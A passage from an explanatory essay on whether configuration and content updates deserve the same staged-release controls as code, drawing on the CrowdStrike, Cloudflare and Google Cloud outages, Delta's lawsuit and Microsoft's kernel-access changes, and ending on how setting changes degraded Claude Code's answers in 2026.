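Meyers said that new content goes first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and that customers can now choose to wait longer. He suggested early adoption for test machines and a longer wait for the most critical systems, but warned that those systems would lack the latest threat information. CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy*, an undated reference page for administrators, lists delays of up to 72 hours after general release. Its sample policy for critical systems delays most kinds of content by 24 to 72 hours but delivers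 lists of things to allow or block immediately.

If a fast-spreading attack appeared while a hospital had its servers on a 72-hour delay, somebody at the hospital would have to change the setting. Representative Troy Carter asked Meyers whether CrowdStrike could overrule a customer's choice when the risk was serious enough, and Meyers answered, "No, sir." He did not say whether the company can shorten its own earlier release stages in an emergency.

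Without an override, the hospital could spend three days exposed to an attack that CrowdStrike already knows how to detect. But an override would also reopen the route that failed on 19 July, and a security company would struggle to keep it for rare occasions. Microsoft says it very rarely uses its emergency route for Azure, but most changes to Azure have nothing to do with an attack. Nearly every content update at CrowdStrike responds to a threat, so an engineer could call almost any of them urgent.

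According to CrowdStrike's executive summary, the update of 19 July was meant to gather telemetry, meaning data about activity on customers' machines, on newly observed attack techniques. That data would have helped analysts find intruders, but it's hard to see which customer needed it within the hour. An emergency route could exclude updates like this one by accepting only rules against an attack already under way. It could also still require those rules to run on a small group of machines for a few minutes first.

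## The argument for holding content to the controls on code

Engineers who reject the exemption think a company should choose the checks for a change based on how much damage a mistake could do, whatever kind of file the change is in. Suppose someone adds "the" to the spam filter's word list for their own mailbox. Their mail goes to junk, and they notice within a day. If an email company makes the same edit to a list that all its customers share, everyone's mail goes to junk at once. Only the shared list needs a staged rollout.

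The damage a faulty file does also depends on what the program reading it can break. A spam filter that fails while reading its word list stops sorting mail, but CrowdStrike's sensor crashed the whole computer. At the September 2024 hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell argued that because CrowdStrike had deep access to its customers' operating systems, it was obliged to test every update rigorously, "even if it is P-Code". P-code is instructions that an interpreter carries out, which fairly describes CrowdStrike's detection rules.

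A content update was at least as dangerous as a new version of the sensor. A faulty sensor version would have crashed CrowdStrike's own machines and those of a few early adopters first, whereas a faulty content update reached every Windows customer who was online. CrowdStrike therefore applied its lightest checks to the changes that could reach the most machines fastest.

CrowdStrike's main defence was that the program reading the content had already passed every test, but a staged rollout tests a program only with the data in use at the time. A later file can send the program down a path that no earlier file used, and that code then runs for the first time on every customer's machine. In effect, the company has released untried code to everyone at once, even though it sent only data.

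### CrowdStrike's reversal

Meyers told Representative Laurel Lee that "we are now treating the content updates as code". The company had announced the change within days of the outage. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update* reported in July 2024 that CrowdStrike had pledged to roll out content in stages and monitor both the sensor and the computer.

CrowdStrike changed its practice without admitting that the old practice was at fault. When Lee asked Meyers whether the failure to release the update in phases had ended up being catastrophic, Meyers described the new approach. In later written answers, the company blamed a "confluence of factors". According to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024), nobody at the hearing asked Meyers why CrowdStrike had not treated content as code earlier, and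 the company did not reply when the outlet emailed the same question. Meyers had offered the label "configuration" as the reason, and no one pressed him on why the label should have determined how content was handled.

Meyers doubted that the new practice was an industry standard. When Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the hearing, said competitors thought CrowdStrike's frequent updates to software in the kernel broke industry standards, Meyers replied that he knew of no standards on the subject. He may be right about security companies. But Microsoft and Amazon already told engineers in their cloud businesses to give configuration the same checks as code, so the idea was ordinary among companies of CrowdStrike's size and larger.

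Meyers described the new release stages as concentric rings. The innermost ring is CrowdStrike's own machines, and it would have mattered most on 19 July. He told Representative Morgan Luttrell that if the same thing happened again, CrowdStrike would detect it before any customer received the file. Luttrell had been asking whether the company ever tested its rules together, and Meyers said it now does so internally before early adopters get them.

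Customers choose their place in the outer rings, and TechTarget's *What the Delta-CrowdStrike lawsuit may mean for IT contracts* notes that they can also decline an update. The protection that the early-adopter ring gives everyone else depends on who joins it. If most customers follow Meyers's advice and enrol their test machines, the ring will hold many spare laptops and few machines that run a hospital laboratory or an airport gate, and a fault that appears only with unusual software will reach general availability.

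In his answers to the subcommittee, Meyers did not say how many machines each ring holds, how long CrowdStrike waits between rings, or what reading would make it stop a rollout. The protection depends on those numbers, and more so for CrowdStrike than for a company like Google, because a rollback often cannot reach a machine that has already crashed. Nearly all the benefit must come from keeping the early rings small and watching them for long enough.

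### Delta's lawsuit

Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike on 25 October 2024, accusing it of breach of contract, gross negligence and deceptive business practices, among other things. According to ASIS International, the airline estimated that it had cancelled 7,000 flights, affecting about 1.3 million people over five days, and put its direct losses at more than $500 million.

Delta's complaint against CrowdStrike makes a legal claim close to the argument for code controls. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's allegations that CrowdStrike sent out the update without minimal testing or staged deployment, and installed it on Delta's computers without the airline's knowledge or consent. Delta also alleges that the update bypassed safeguards, according to ch-aviation (2025).

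CrowdStrike's account supports some of this. The company did not use a staged rollout, and Microsoft's certification covered the sensor but not content written afterwards. Delta says a test on a single computer would have caught the error, and CrowdStrike's explanation of the crash implies the same. The phrase "without minimal testing" is more open to dispute, since the validator did check the file and CrowdStrike had stress-tested the Template Type in March. It is for a court to decide whether any of this amounts to gross negligence, which is roughly a failure to take even slight care.

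On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia let much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike go ahead. She was deciding a motion to dismiss, in which a judge takes the allegations as true, and she did not find that CrowdStrike had been negligent. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes her reasons. Delta had specifically alleged that a test on one computer would have exposed the fault, and CrowdStrike's own president had said publicly that the company did something "horribly wrong". She held that this was enough to state a claim under the "indulgent standards" for such a motion. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* cites legal experts who say that Georgia's courts can dismiss a complaint only if they are certain that no claim is possible, a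 lower bar for the plaintiff than in federal court.

News reports differ on how much of Delta's lawsuit survived. Transportation Today reports that the judge dismissed the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive practices. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* says she kept a narrowed fraud claim, that CrowdStrike had falsely promised not to introduce an "unauthorized back door", and other outlets also report that part of the fraud case survived. All of them agree that the claims of gross negligence and computer trespass (using a computer without permission) can proceed.

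The trespass claim bears directly on the exemption. CrowdStrike's customers could hold back new versions of the sensor, but until the outage they could not hold back content updates. If Delta wins on this point, the court will have to decide whether a customer who agrees to run a security program also agrees to whatever data the vendor later sends.

CrowdStrike argued that Georgia law generally limits claims for purely financial losses under a contract to the terms of that contract. Its outside lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, put the worst case at "single-digit millions" of dollars, according to TechRadar's *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge*. Transportation Today also reads the ruling as suggesting a cap on damages.

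If Carlinsky is right, CrowdStrike would pay under $10 million of the $500 million Delta claims to have lost, or less than 2%. Representative William Timmons had told Meyers that damages were the main reason such an outage probably wouldn't happen again. With a cap that low, lawsuits would give a security company little reason to slow its updates, and the main reason would have to be the fear of losing customers.

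CrowdStrike denied Delta's claims and filed its own suit to limit its liability. The dispute was ongoing in August 2025, according to AutismIT Wiki's *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the case. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas dismissed a class action by airline passengers. CrowdStrike (2025) reported that the court dismissed the case because federal airline law overrides state claims about airline services. The court therefore did not need to decide whether CrowdStrike had been careless.

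### Cloudflare's firewall rule of July 2019

Postmortems, the reports engineers write after an outage, show that other companies had similar failures before and after CrowdStrike's crash, which suggests the crash was more than one unlucky bug.

Cloudflare runs servers that stand between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. Its web application firewall compares each request to a website with a set of rules describing known attacks. The company's engineers write these rules and often release new ones. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, counted 476 change requests for the rules in the previous 60 days, or about eight a day.

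At 13:42 UTC on 2 July 2019, a Cloudflare engineer released a small change to the rules. One rule contained a regular expression that, in simplified form, matched anything, followed by anything, followed by an equals sign. The program that checked the pattern tried every way of dividing the text between the two "anythings". That took 23 steps for the three characters "x=x", and 555 steps when twenty x's followed the equals sign. Real web requests are far longer. Within minutes, the rule had used up the processors handling web traffic on Cloudflare's servers worldwide. The company lost about 80% of its traffic, and the outage lasted 27 minutes.

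The engineers had set the new rule to "simulate", a trial mode that records what a rule would have blocked but blocks nothing. This would have kept the rule from blocking legitimate visitors by mistake, but the servers still had to run its pattern on every request to record the result.

Cloudflare released software much more slowly than firewall rules. A new version went first to a site that only employees used, then to one serving a small group of non-paying customers, then to three canary sites around the world, and then everywhere, over hours or days. Firewall rules skipped these stages "by design", because Cloudflare wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. In May 2019 it had used this faster process to protect customers against a serious flaw in SharePoint, a Microsoft product. Quicksilver, the system that distributed the rules, could typically deliver a change to every machine in under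 three seconds.

Graham-Cumming wrote that staff had done everything up to the release "correctly". A colleague had approved the change, the automated tests had passed, and there was a rollback plan. But the tests checked whether rules blocked the right requests, not how much processor time they used, and the rollback plan required building the whole firewall twice. Graham-Cumming listed eleven contributing problems, including a procedure that let non-urgent rules go worldwide without stages. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), an outside analysis, judged that sending rules everywhere at once made the incident worse by widening its reach. This is more exact than calling the exemption the cause, because the pattern was faulty either way and a staged rollout would have limited how many websites it took down.

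Cloudflare restored a limit on processor time that engineers had removed by mistake weeks earlier, inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules, and planned to move to a regular expression engine with guaranteed running times. It also promised to release rules in stages, as it did its other software, while keeping an emergency route for attacks already under way. CrowdStrike could have read about these changes five years before its own outage. It too sold protection through rules sent from the cloud and wrote them as regular expressions.

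### Blank fields at Google Cloud

Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies, uses a program called Service Control to check requests against each customer's quotas and policies. On 29 May 2025 Google added code to it for a new kind of quota check and released the code region by region. But no policy used the new check yet, so the code did not run during the rollout.

On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone added a policy that mistakenly contained blank fields. Google manages quotas globally, so it copies such data around the world almost instantly, according to its incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced on a status page. Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use a value that wasn't there, and crashed. It then went into a crash loop in every region at once, according to the report as quoted by Willison (2025).

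This incident is almost the same as the example of the spam filter that crashes on a blank line, and it closely resembles the CrowdStrike outage. In both incidents, the company released faulty code in stages, but the staged release did not reveal the fault because no data triggered it. A data file later triggered it everywhere within minutes.

Google had built in a "red button" for switching off the new check, but not a feature flag, which lets engineers turn new code on gradually. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, with a flag Google would have enabled the check region by region, starting with internal projects, and would have caught the fault early. That remedy controls the code, not the data. It works well for the first use of a new feature, but it doesn't help when code that has run for years fails on an input nobody has tried before.

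### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Old code failed twice at Cloudflare in late 2025. On 18 November, the failure was in its bot-detection system, where a machine-learning model scores every request using a list of traits called features. Cloudflare rebuilds the file containing that list every five minutes and sends it to its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) explained that the file has to go out often and quickly because attackers change their tactics.

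The file changed that day without anyone editing it, after Cloudflare engineers altered the permissions on the database that produced it at 11:05 UTC. A query that had listed each feature once began to return duplicates, and the file more than doubled in size. The program that read it had memory set aside for at most 200 features and normally used about 60. (Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the published figures don't fully explain how the file passed the limit.) The program checked the limit but had no code to handle a failed check, so it stopped. Visitors to websites behind Cloudflare got error pages from 11:28, and most traffic did not return to normal until 14:30.

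The permissions change itself was rolled out gradually, which made the outage harder to understand. Updated parts of the database produced bad files and the other parts produced good ones, so every five minutes the network might break or recover. Engineers first suspected an attack. The gradual rollout gave no protection, since a bad file from the first updated part could reach every server in the network. Because a machine wrote the file, there was also no proposed edit for a colleague to review.

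Cloudflare's servers failed again on 5 December, for about 25 minutes, affecting customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic. To protect customers against a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, engineers needed the firewall to examine larger requests, and they released that change through the gradual system. During the rollout they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the new size. Nobody needed the tool then and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off through the global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds.

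Cloudflare's engineers followed the written procedure and used a standard switch for disabling a misbehaving rule, but the company had never applied that switch to a rule that runs other rules. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the older version of its software skipped the rule as instructed, then looked for the rule's results, which did not exist. The error had been in the code for many years.

After its November outage, Cloudflare listed more global off switches among its remedies, but an off switch delivered globally triggered its December outage. An instant global change has also ended an outage. In July 2019 Cloudflare recovered by using a "global terminate" to disable the firewall everywhere. A company that abolished instant changes would lose its quickest way of stopping some failures.

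Cloudflare staff also had trouble reaching their internal tools, which can make a rollback plan hard to carry out. In 2019 they could not log in because Cloudflare protected those tools with its own products, which were down. In 2025 the company again reported that its security systems had kept people from the tools they needed.

### Fast routes and ordinary changes

Each company had a reason for its fast route, usually the need to respond quickly to attackers, but few of the changes that caused the outages were that urgent.

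| Outage | What changed | Why the route was fast | Did this change need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2 July 2019 | A firewall rule on trial | To block new attacks | No, the rule blocked nothing |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Two rules for gathering data on named pipes | To detect new attacks | Probably not within the hour |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | A quota policy | To manage quotas globally | Probably not, as the code for it had waited two weeks |
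| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | An automatic list of traits of bots | To keep up with new bots | No, the additions were duplicates |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Switching off a test tool | To change or disable things at once | No, the tool did not affect customers |

Cloudflare said both of its 2025 outages resulted from deployments meant to protect customers. That is a fair description of the systems involved, and the engineers in December were responding to a real emergency. But they had judged a gradual release suitable for the urgent part of their work, the increase in request size.

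These cases weaken the claim that speed justifies the exemption. The need for speed supports a fast route for rules that respond to an attack in progress, but the companies also sent routine changes through their fast routes. They did so because the file type determined the route, and nobody had to say whether a change was urgent. Cloudflare's 2019 remedy addresses this directly by making staged rollout the default, with an exception for active attacks.

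The necessary wait would also have been short. In 2019 the first automatic alarm at Cloudflare went off three minutes after the release. On 18 November 2025 a test detected the errors three minutes after they began, and on 5 December the company declared an incident three minutes after the change. Errors from a small canary group would be harder to spot, so a ten-minute wait there is a more reasonable assumption. If roughly 88% of attacks come within 48 hours of a published method, spread evenly over that time, a ten-minute delay would expose customers to about 0.3% of the attacks (0.88 × (1/6)/48).

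The outages also bear on the claim that tested code makes new data safe. In all five, the program already had a fault, or lacked a safeguard, when the data arrived. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's sensor dated from February, Google's bug was two weeks old, and the one behind Cloudflare's December outage was many years old. Staged releases had not exposed them. In at least the CrowdStrike, Google and December cases, this was because no earlier data had made the program perform the operation that failed.

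### Rolling out configuration like software

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) is the fullest statement by any of these companies of the case against the exemption. On 19 December 2025 Cloudflare announced a company-wide programme that took priority over all other work. It released software to employees first, then to growing percentages of customers, and rolled it back automatically if anything looked wrong. "We have not applied that methodology to configuration changes", the company wrote. It said that being able to change the network almost instantly is often useful but rarely necessary.

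This came more than six years after the promise to release firewall rules in stages. That promise didn't cover other kinds of files, including the list of bot traits and the global settings, which still went out instantly. Cloudflare had changed the process only for the team that had failed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, put "(again)" in its headline about the December outage and named global configuration changes in general as the danger.

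Cloudflare releases software through a process it calls health mediated deployment. Each team decides in advance which measurements indicate success or failure, how the rollout will proceed, and what happens if a step fails. The system checks the measurements at each step and automatically starts a rollback if they indicate failure. Some services wait longer between steps than others. Cloudflare planned to extend the process to the configuration of all its production systems, and to improve error handling and emergency access for staff, by the end of March 2026.

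On 1 May 2026 Cloudflare reported that the programme was complete. It had built a tool called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change and releases it gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback. Teams could do this before, but each had to build much of it themselves, and it was done inconsistently. Once a team marks a file or setting for staged release in Snapstone, every later change to it goes out in stages.

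Cloudflare's May 2026 report describes a narrower scope than the December plan, which spoke of controlled deployment for "any configuration change". The report says that internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases". It says that teams whose products handle customers' traffic now release all their configuration gradually. But it also says that the company worked by identifying high-risk pipelines, and that when a review finds a dangerous kind of setting, the fix is to bring it into Snapstone. This still depends on someone recognising the danger first, and before December 2025 nobody at Cloudflare had seen a switch for a test tool as dangerous.

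Cloudflare's customers edit their own settings, such as the address records that tell browsers where to find a website, and those edits have long reached most of the network within seconds. This speed fits the principle that checks should be proportional to the possible damage, since a mistake in one customer's address record mostly hurts that customer. It would no longer fit if an odd value in one customer's settings could crash a program that serves every customer.

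The programme also provides some evidence on the objection that, with many updates a day, staged releases would overlap until no one could tell which had caused a problem. In one week of spring 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments of the software that runs customers' programs on its network. That is about seven a day, not far below CrowdStrike's 10 to 12 daily content updates. Each deployment began with free customers and spread in waves, often overlapping with the releases before and after it. Cloudflare did not say how often its engineers blamed the wrong release.

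A file rebuilt every five minutes is harder to release gradually. There are 288 versions a day, and if each took an hour to reach the whole network, twelve would be rolling out at any moment. Cloudflare predicts that a repeat of the November fault would now show up early in the deployment, after affecting a small percentage of traffic at most. The large exercise it has described, a drill for more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026, tested emergency access to its systems, not the rollout of a bad file.

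### The changes that caused no outage

These outages were chosen because something went badly wrong, so they don't show how dangerous a configuration change usually is. In 2019 Quicksilver carried about 350 changes a second, or about 30 million a day, many of them made by customers. The list of bot traits alone is sent out about 105,000 times a year. Cloudflare said that in the six years before November 2025 no other outage had stopped most of its core traffic. A fair estimate would need a count of the harmless changes that each company's own engineers made by the fast route, and nobody has published one.

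A collection of famous outages also leaves out almost all the successes of staged rollouts, while including the worst results of releasing everything at once. When a canary catches a bad file, a few machines misbehave for ten minutes and the company has no reason to publish a postmortem. Three of the five outages come from one company with one system for distributing changes, so the five are weaker evidence than five independent cases would be.

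A better test would compare outages per change between staged and instant releases at the same company, over the same years and for similar kinds of file. Cloudflare could now try something like this with the configuration it has moved into Snapstone, but its teams presumably moved the riskiest files first, which would distort the comparison.

The best-known outages were also easy to detect. A canary is good at catching a server that stops answering, because that sets off an alarm in minutes. On 18 November, Cloudflare's new software crashed on the oversized file, but the older version kept running and gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who had chosen to block bots turned away large numbers of real people, while the software reported no errors.

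## The argument for limiting what any update can break

A canary can miss a silent fault like the one that gave every Cloudflare visitor a bot score of zero. Some engineers conclude that faulty updates will always get through, however many checks a company adds, so they want companies to design software that limits the harm a faulty update can do. In the example of the spam filter that crashes on a blank line, a staged rollout reduces the number of people who receive the line, while a better design limits what the crash does to each of them. For CrowdStrike, a better design would move as much of the sensor as possible out of the Windows kernel.

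### Why a fault in the kernel stops the machine

Windows runs ordinary programs in user mode. Each program has its own memory, and the processor prevents it from touching any other program's. If a spam filter tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, the processor interrupts it and passes control to the kernel. The kernel closes the filter and reclaims its memory, and other programs keep running.

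Kernel drivers share memory with the rest of the operating system, so a faulty driver may already have overwritten data that controls the disk or another driver. No program above the kernel can close the faulty driver and clean up. Windows therefore halts on purpose, because a damaged system that kept running might write corrupted data over its owner's files. CrowdStrike's driver had only attempted a bad read, which may have damaged nothing, but Windows had no safe way to confirm that.

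### What security companies do there

Meyers gave the House Committee on Homeland Security four reasons for running security software in the kernel. He said a kernel driver can observe everything that happens on the machine, stop a malicious action before it finishes, and perform better. It is also better protected against tampering, which matters because intruders often try to switch off security software first. He cited Scattered Spider, a criminal group that regularly raises its own privileges to kernel level to disable such tools.

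Microsoft also sells security software that uses kernel drivers. David Weston, its vice president for enterprise and operating system security, gave similar reasons in the July 2024 post on security tools. A driver can load early enough to catch malicious software that starts before any ordinary program. It can also resist an intruder with administrator powers, who could shut down most programs in user mode.

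Performance matters because a security product has to inspect so many events. If it runs in user mode, the kernel has to pass it each event and sometimes wait for an answer. If each exchange took ten microseconds and a busy server had 10,000 events a second (both figures are invented), the exchanges would use 0.1 seconds of processor time every second, or a tenth of one core. A company that sells security software to banks and airlines would not want to add that load to every server.

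Representative Laurel Lee asked Meyers whether updating content in user mode could have prevented the outage. He answered that kernel visibility was critical and that the kernel was the most effective place to get it. Lee said that the most effective way was not the only way, and Meyers replied that using the kernel was the industry standard. In written answers after the hearing, CrowdStrike went further, saying that security products for Windows "require kernel access".

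Most of these reasons support having some code in the kernel, but they don't establish that the Content Interpreter, which reads new rules several times a day, has to be there. A small driver could report that a program has created a named pipe, and an ordinary program could compare the pipe's name with the rules. Performance is the best argument for keeping the comparison in the kernel, but CrowdStrike did not tell the committee how much slower comparing names outside the kernel would be.

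### A smaller sensor

Weston recommended roughly this division. In his design, a minimal kernel sensor collects data and enforces decisions, while programs in user mode, which can restart if they fail, manage updates and parse content. Microsoft had similarly moved the code that reads font files out of the kernel. Font files are comparable to detection rules because both are complicated data from outside that a program must interpret.

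He also answered the worry about tampering. Windows can run a security program as a protected process, which an administrator cannot shut down in the ordinary way, or put its sensitive parts in an enclave, a region of memory isolated from the rest of the system. These defences are weaker against an intruder who has already reached the kernel, which is one reason to keep a small driver there.

At the hearing, Meyers objected that "things can crash in user space too" (user space is another name for user mode). Representative Eric Swalwell then asked whether a crash there would affect only the application, whereas a kernel crash could take down the whole system, and Meyers said yes. He thereby conceded most of the argument for the proposal, which was meant to limit the damage from crashes rather than prevent them.

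His objection has more force for a security product than for a spam filter. If Windows needs the product's approval before starting any program and the product crashes, Windows can either allow every program, which leaves the machine unprotected (failing open), or block them all, which makes the machine useless (failing closed). A product that fails closed could disable an airline's check-in desks without any fault in the kernel.

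A security product can also do harm while working as designed. If a bad rule identifies a hospital's patient-record program as malicious, the product will block it and staff will be unable to open records. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11*, an Italian report on Microsoft's later changes, similarly notes that a security process outside the kernel can still hang, slow the machine or apply wrong rules, but that the fault is easier to contain.

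### The Symantec failure of 2007

Swalwell raised Symantec's faulty 2007 update because he thought the industry had already learned how to limit this kind of damage. Of the three changes he said Symantec made afterwards, only incremental releases reduce how many machines receive a bad update. Removing code from the kernel limits the damage to each machine, and automatic rollback shortens recovery.

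Swalwell said he wanted to know whether CrowdStrike had considered the Symantec incident when it designed its own process, but he did not ask Meyers. He compared the case with a 2023 break-in at Microsoft, which a government review board had concluded Microsoft could have prevented with controls its competitors introduced nearly 15 years earlier. Swalwell did not describe Symantec's fault in detail or say how well its changes worked. The precedent therefore shows that these remedies were available 17 years before CrowdStrike's outage, but gives little evidence of how much protection they provided.

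### Microsoft's conditions for security vendors

Microsoft met security companies, including CrowdStrike, in September 2024 to discuss kernel access and safer releases. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft's Take on Kernel Access and Safe Deployment Following CrowdStrike Incident* said the subject had no simple solution. According to Security Boulevard's *After CrowdStrike Crash, Microsoft Mulls New Windows Security Tools* (2024), Weston wrote after the meeting that customers and vendors had asked for more security functions outside the kernel, combined with safe deployment practices.

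That November Microsoft started the Windows Resiliency Initiative to prevent such failures and speed up recovery from them. Microsoft (2024) announced that its agreement with security vendors requires all updates to their products to be gradual, go out through deployment rings and be monitored for harm. The requirement makes no exception for content updates. If vendors follow it as written, the exemption will end across the Windows security industry, including at companies that never had an outage like CrowdStrike's.

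Microsoft applies the rule through the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its partnership with makers of antivirus and similar products. SecurityWeek reported that members also commit to testing how they respond to incidents. Since 1 April 2025, antivirus vendors have had to meet the programme's newer requirements to keep the right to sign their drivers, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what’s next* (2025). Windows normally refuses to load unsigned drivers, so a vendor that lost this right could not ship new drivers.

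Microsoft did not explain there how it checks that vendors comply. It also competes with these vendors. Weston acknowledged the competition in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment* but said helping the vendors succeed was in Microsoft's interest. A vendor may still dislike having a rival decide whether its release process is good enough.

The threat of losing driver-signing rights matters less to a vendor that no longer needs a driver. Microsoft still has other leverage, because members of the programme also get access to protected processes, which a vendor would want for a security product that runs in user mode. CRN reported that the vendors' commitments apply whether their products run in kernel mode or user mode.

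### What is in force in late 2026

Microsoft promised selected vendors a private preview of a platform for running security products in user mode, "just as apps do", in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (June 2025). The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026). Windows now watches activity in the kernel and reports it to the security product, which can tell Windows to block an action. The first release covers areas including files, running processes, the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of system resources. Windows also has a way to recover if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble at startup.

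The announcement does not mean that security products have left the kernel. Only Bitdefender's free antivirus program and Sophos Endpoint were due to adopt the platform by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike's Falcon is due to follow in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft's Defender is due to have a preview version. ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI gave dates in the first half of 2027.

Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, called the platform a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already have. CrowdStrike does not describe it as a replacement for its driver, and Ionescu's statement does not commit the company to moving the Content Interpreter out of the kernel. If the interpreter stays there, customers will depend on the length checks added after the outage, which stop the particular error that caused it, and on the staged rollout.

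In November 2025 Microsoft said it would continue to support other companies' drivers, and that some, such as graphics drivers, would stay in the kernel for speed. It planned to require stricter tests before signing drivers, and to isolate drivers so that their faults spread less. It expected the amount of code running in the kernel, including code for printers, cameras and networking, to fall greatly "over the coming years".

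Work on recovery has moved faster. In August 2025 Microsoft released Quick Machine Recovery, which works when a widespread fault stops computers from starting. An affected computer starts a small repair system stored on it, connects to the network and receives a fix from Microsoft. In 2024 technicians had to repair many machines by hand. By November 2025 the repair system worked over wired connections, and Microsoft planned to add corporate wifi and was starting to test a feature that returns a single PC to its exact state at an earlier time.

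### Using more than one vendor

Customers can limit the harm themselves by not putting the same product on every machine. In his statement for the hearing, Representative Bennie Thompson blamed part of the outage's reach on customers' dependence on a few vendors and called for more diversity among vendors. Speaking from memory, Mark Green, who chaired the full committee, said he thought American Airlines had kept some systems running because its routers were different.

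Suppose a hospital's only security product has a 1% chance each year of crashing every machine. On average, the hospital loses 1% of its machines to crashes each year. If it moves half its machines to a second product with the same risk, the average stays the same (0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 1% = 1%). The chance of some outage in a given year nearly doubles, to about 2%, but the chance of losing every machine in the same year falls from 1% to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

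Dividing computers between two security products makes sense for a hospital that can treat patients with half its computers but not without any. But its staff then have to learn both products, and each product monitors only half of an attack that spreads across the network. A small hospital may reasonably decide that this weakens its everyday security too much.

### What it would have changed on 19 July

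If the Content Interpreter had run in user mode and CrowdStrike had still sent the faulty file to everyone, the interpreter would have crashed at the next named-pipe event, restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again. If the product failed open, the airlines' computers would have kept working with weaker protection and stayed online. They could then have downloaded the good file without a visit from a technician once CrowdStrike restored it, 78 minutes after sending the faulty one.

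The table compares this with the other remedies. It assumes that a staged rollout would have stopped after the first 1% of the affected machines, an invented figure.

| Change to the events of 19 July | Machines affected | Effect on each machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 8.5 million | Crashed, and many needed repair by hand |
| Staged rollout | About 85,000 | Crashed, and many needed repair by hand |
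| Automatic recovery | About 8.5 million | Crashed, then received a repair over the network if it could connect |
| Interpreter in user mode | About 8.5 million | Kept running with weaker protection |
| Interpreter in user mode and staged rollout | About 85,000 | Kept running with weaker protection |

Moving the interpreter out of the kernel would have prevented most of the harm even without a staged rollout. The faulty update would still have weakened protection on millions of machines at once, and an intruder already inside a network can do a lot of damage in 78 minutes. Green thought that a staged rollout alone "would have prevented what happened from happening", which is nearly right. It would have spared about 99% of the machines, but the other 85,000 would still have crashed.

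Limiting the damage an update can do doesn't replace a staged rollout. If CrowdStrike sent out a rule that blocked a hospital's record program, it would do as much harm from user mode as from the kernel, and only a gradual release would keep it from reaching every hospital. A staged rollout can also miss a fault. If a rule crashes the interpreter only on the first day of a new year, a rollout in March will find nothing, and by January every machine will have the rule. The best protection then is an interpreter that can fail without taking the computer down. Weston's July 2024 post similarly warned that a memory fault like CrowdStrike's can cause widespread outages when a company releases updates without safe deployment practices.

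The approach also depends on whether customers can do without the program that fails. The faults at Cloudflare and Google Cloud hit programs outside the kernel, but those programs handled customers' traffic, so a crash still stopped the service. Cloudflare needed its software to keep using the last good file when a new one was faulty. A security sensor is easier to contain because an airline can check in passengers without it for an hour.

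Limiting what an update can break makes it less risky to release an urgent one quickly. If the worst a new rule can do is switch off part of the sensor until the next download, CrowdStrike could reasonably send it to everyone during an attack after a ten-minute trial on a few machines. If the rule could crash the computer, the same trial would be weak protection against a failure that could stop a customer's whole business.

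## How changes to prompts, routing rules and classifiers have gone wrong at AI companies

CrowdStrike's bad file crashed computers and Cloudflare's bad rule took down websites, so engineers quickly learned that something was wrong. An AI product with a bad setting usually keeps answering, but its answers get worse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both described such changes, and some of the faults lasted for weeks. Staff made these changes in good faith, unlike the edit to the Grok chatbot's prompt that its maker, xAI, called unauthorised in May 2025.

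### A default, a bug and a length limit

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant, which uses a Claude model to read files, edit code and run tests on a developer's computer. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code's answers had got worse. On 23 April it published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes. None of them altered a model's weights, and businesses that used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

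On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long to answer that the program looked frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the program explained the new default, and anyone could change it back. Most people didn't, even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

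Anthropic made this change knowing that quality would fall a little, and wrongly thought users would accept that in return for speed. Its tests could measure the loss of quality but not how much users would mind.

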